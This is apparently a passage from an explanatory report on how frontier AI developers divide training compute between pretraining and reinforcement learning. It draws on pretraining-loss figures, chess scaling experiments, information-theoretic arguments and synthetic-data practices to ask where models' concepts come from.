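A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one training chip. The 0.2% figure for DeepSeek-V3 understates post-training's contribution, because the model also trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1 models, and the figure probably leaves out the compute used to train those. For R1-Zero, post-training used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, or about 17% of the total.

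xAI's statement reveals less than it seems to. Suppose Grok 3 and Grok 4 had equally large pretraining runs. If Grok 3's RL took 2% as much compute as its pretraining, Grok 4's took 20%. If Grok 3's took 10%, Grok 4's RL matched its pretraining. "Pretraining scale" suggests something closer to the second case, but it could also just describe the cluster of 200,000 chips that xAI used.

Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining grew four- to fivefold a year. If RL started at 10% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would overtake pretraining in a little over five months. No developer could sustain that rate for long, because once RL takes most of the compute, it can't grow faster than the total. The estimate makes it plausible that some current models receive as much RL as pretraining,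 but it doesn't show that any particular model does.

RL's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in operations or GPU-hours. During RL, a model spends much of its time writing answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. If RL accounted for 20% of a model's training operations, and the chips ran at 10% of their maximum speed during RL and 25% during pretraining, RL would take 38% of the GPU-hours. A developer could truthfully report RL's share as either 20% or 38%.

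### What pretraining loss reveals

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use such figures to set common limits on progress. Kaplan's article is Anthropic's reply. Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text, so it doesn't measure what the model later learns from RL. Comparing it with a model's overall ability gives a rough idea of how much the later training added.

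The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of Kaplan's figures. The last column is Anthropic's index of capabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, which predict text almost equally well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

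That period seems to be over. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures, excluding an internal model, and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Some of this acceleration could be an artifact, because OpenAI acknowledges that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, and a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have affected the earlier figures. Still, the later improvement is large enough that OpenAI probably hasn't simply replaced pretraining with RL.

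Pachocki goes further, asserting that developers' many methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from predicting a very large amount of data. If he is right, most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining, even when RL accounts for most of the difference between two products. The loss figures are compatible with this but don't establish it, because they measure results rather than where the compute went.

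They are also a poor guide to ordinary human concepts, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code. A model can get much better at predicting code without getting better at predicting how people describe animals or furniture.

According to oaoage, Kaplan objects to a limit on pretraining loss partly because it would push developers toward RL, which might be more dangerous. RL's share of training could therefore rise because of safety rules as well as for technical reasons.

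### Research that never reaches the finished model

The compute that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a company's research and development spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this share for three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their total spending when they went public, but the total for OpenAI is itself an estimate.

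| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, models the companies never released, and generating synthetic data. Most of this spending affects a model's concepts only indirectly. Researchers may learn which method to use from an abandoned experiment, but the experiment doesn't change the parameters of the model they release. Synthetic data has a direct effect because the final model trains on it.

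In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a breakdown of its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, in one week of July, safety work took about 6% of research compute and research led by AI systems took about 12%. These categories describe the purpose of the work, and either could include both pretraining and RL, so the company-wide figures don't show how compute was split between the two kinds of training.

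### The best split for a fixed budget

If developers try to get the most from their compute, experiments on small models may indicate how RL's share of it will change. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments with chess, because full sweeps over pretraining and RL would take too much compute with large language models. Their models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and the same kind of network as a language model, but a vocabulary of only 81 symbols for pieces, squares and special moves.

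Training had the usual three stages. The models first learned to predict the next move in games people had played online. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. In reinforcement learning, they solved puzzles and received a reward only if every move was correct.

The researchers then took copies of each model from different points in pretraining and used the rest of a fixed compute budget for RL. With small budgets, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pretraining, because RL improved weak models only slowly. As the budget grew, additional pretraining helped less, and the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

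Shen and colleagues summarized the results in a formula for the share of puzzles a model solves on its first attempt,

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C<sub>RL</sub> the compute spent on RL and C<sub>ref</sub> a fixed reference amount. The first term is higher for models that predict human moves better. In the second, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, g, which is larger for models that had more pretraining. Good pretraining therefore raises both the level a model reaches and the speed at which RL improves it. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes a similar pattern at Cursor, where lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL.

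When the researchers used the formula to calculate the best split for other models, RL's share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. These figures are a weak guide to leading models because the largest budget in the calculation was 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a hundred-thousandth of the ceiling Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same relationship between pretraining loss and results after RL, but that test did not measure the best split.

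The best share of compute for RL also depends on the goal. RL barely raised the chance that Shen and colleagues' larger models would solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised it further. A developer who wanted a wide range of possible solutions would therefore use a smaller share of compute for RL than one who wanted a reliable first answer.

The chess models also show that RL can do more than reinforce moves a model already rates as likely. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened some wrong moves that were already likely. Raising an unlikely move doesn't require the model to learn a new concept, though it may require giving more weight to one it already has.

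### How much information RL provides

A training stage can use a large share of compute without contributing a large share of what a model learns. Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) that RL on long tasks provides far less information per unit of compute than pretraining does.

A model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token in pretraining, because that is how many bits it takes to identify one token out of about 100,000. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 new bits for most of pretraining, because a trained model can already predict most of the information in the next token from context.

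In RL on a task that a program scores as right or wrong, the model writes a long attempt and then learns only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result provides an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0.08 when p is 0.99. A model learns least from tasks it nearly always passes or fails.

Ord considers a million tokens a reasonable guess for the length of one RL attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or two. Such an attempt provides at most 1 bit, while pretraining on a million tokens would provide about 3 million bits for roughly the same compute. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, closer to those of the early reasoning models, RL would provide up to 100 bits over the same million tokens, still 30,000 times less than pretraining.

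Suppose a developer spends equal compute on pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), enough for 10 trillion tokens each. Pretraining would provide about 30 trillion bits of information, while RL with million-token attempts would provide at most 10 million. If only the amount of information mattered, the model's concepts would still come almost entirely from its pretraining data.

Ord points out that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Much of the information in pretraining is also nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while success at a task is always relevant to that task. Partial credit could raise the limit for RL, although he doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a detailed score.

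AlphaZero is a more serious problem for using the argument to predict what happens to concepts. A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so the result provides at most about 1.6 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 3). AlphaZero still acquired many chess concepts, partly by learning from the better moves its search found. A system can therefore learn a great deal by calculation, with very little information from outside.

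Ord attributes RL's success to its ability to teach narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents far surpassed people at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. He predicts that, as developers rely more on RL, models will improve mainly on the tasks they train on, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. This suggests that RL would change models' concepts most in fields such as mathematics and programming and leave everyday categories mostly unchanged. Ord based his prediction partly on the assumption that pretraining had stopped improving much, which was reasonable in October 2025 but no longer fits OpenAI's figures.

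Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes a separate claim by Ord, about the value of RL compared with letting a model reason for longer. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, about 100 times more reasoning raised the score from around 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the gain from RL was roughly half as large, he calculated that RL would need 10,000 times more compute (100 × 100) to match the gain from reasoning.

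Epoch AI replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that RL methods have probably improved since. In one comparison at a smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one. These points weaken the figure of 10,000 but don't affect the argument about bits, which depends on the length of an attempt and the kind of score.

Both sides agree that RL helps largely by letting a model make good use of longer reasoning, and that it doesn't seem to make the model do much more in each step. That fits the evidence from small models, where most features stayed similar after RL. A model can solve harder problems by applying concepts it already has over more steps.

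### Synthetic text and data without words

Compute shares don't measure how much of the training data comes from people. Epoch AI reports that leading models increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Its clearest figure is for phi-4. GPT-4o generated much of that model's training material, which took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

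The share of compute used to write synthetic data doesn't show what share of the training text is synthetic. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. If the model that writes the data has ten times as many parameters as the model trained on it, each synthetic token takes about 20 operations to write and 6 to train on, per parameter of the smaller model. Using 25% of the pretraining compute for writing would then produce only 7.5% as many tokens as the smaller model trains on. If that model trained on each of those tokens five times, they would make up 37.5% of its training.

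Models also supply data in less obvious ways. Meta used distillation to train its smaller Llama 4 models, which learned to imitate the probabilities a larger model assigned to words. The developers of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, used models to create RL environments, including the tools, tasks and scoring rules. Cursor built Composer 2 on a successor, Kimi K2.5, by adding pretraining on a code-heavy mixture, followed by RL. For Composer 2.5, Cursor reports also using synthetic data. By this point, human text has passed through several stages of selection and rewriting.

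Synthetic text is still second-hand human language. A model that writes about dogs and trucks uses the English words for them, and another model that learns to predict its text needs the same distinctions. The main risks are that synthetic text repeats people's omissions, as synthetic captions do, or loses rare distinctions because the first model seldom mentions them. Data from games, simulators and sensors, by contrast, contain no words unless someone adds them. The table shows which distinctions a model benefits from learning with each kind of data.

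| Training data | Who chose the words | Useful distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | People | Those that help to predict what people write |
| Synthetic text | A model that learned from people | Those that help to predict what that model writes |
| A language model's own attempts in RL | The model itself | Those that lead to a high score |
| Chess games between people | No words | Those that help to predict people's moves |
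| Self-play in a game or simulator | No words | Those that help to win or reach a goal |
| Recordings from cameras and other sensors | No words, unless people add labels | Those that help to predict or control what the sensors record |

The third row is probably the most important for current language models. Their attempts begin in human language, so RL on them is closer to training on synthetic text than to self-play. But the attempts a model learns from are selected by score, regardless of whether people would have put things that way. Code is also a mixed case, because programming languages are artificial and a computer can check the results, but people choose names such as "customer" and "invoice" for the things their programs handle.

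The kinds of training in the last two rows give a model the most freedom to depart from human categories, but they can also supply human distinctions that text mostly lacks. For example, a robot that picks up cups needs precise information about where they are, which way they face and how hard it can grip them. Replacing text with sensor data could therefore make some of a model's concepts less human-like and others more so.

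### Learning mainly from experience

Some researchers want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions rather than by imitating people, which David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) called an "era of experience". Shen and colleagues cite AlphaZero as the standard example. The earlier AlphaGo began by imitating human games of Go, and AlphaZero did better without that step.

Shen and colleagues consider it impractical at present for language models to learn from experience alone, because there are so many things a model could write that one with random parameters would almost never earn a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular ten-token answer at random is 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing opponents as weak as itself.

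In practice, learning from experience starts with concepts learned from human text, though enough reinforcement learning could in principle replace any that bring no reward.

Developers could reduce that risk by continuing to train on human text during RL. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show how to combine the two. In their method, RL amounts to imitating the model's own correct attempts. If 2 of 8 attempts at a problem are correct, each of those two receives a weight of 1 divided by the success rate, or 4, and the other six receive none. The model can then learn from these attempts and from ordinary text with the same loss,

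$$L = -\sum_s \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where λ<sub>s</sub> is the share of training that comes from source s, and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to text y after prompt x (which is empty for ordinary text).

Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of text, worked solutions to puzzles, and its own attempts at new puzzles. Mixing these sources produced better results than using them one after another, for the same total compute. Mixing could also preserve more of the model's earlier abilities. They didn't measure the model's concepts, but continued training to predict human text favors representing what people write about. If developers adopt such mixtures, it will be harder to separate pretraining compute from RL compute, and the proportion of human text at each point in training will be more informative than the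 split between them.
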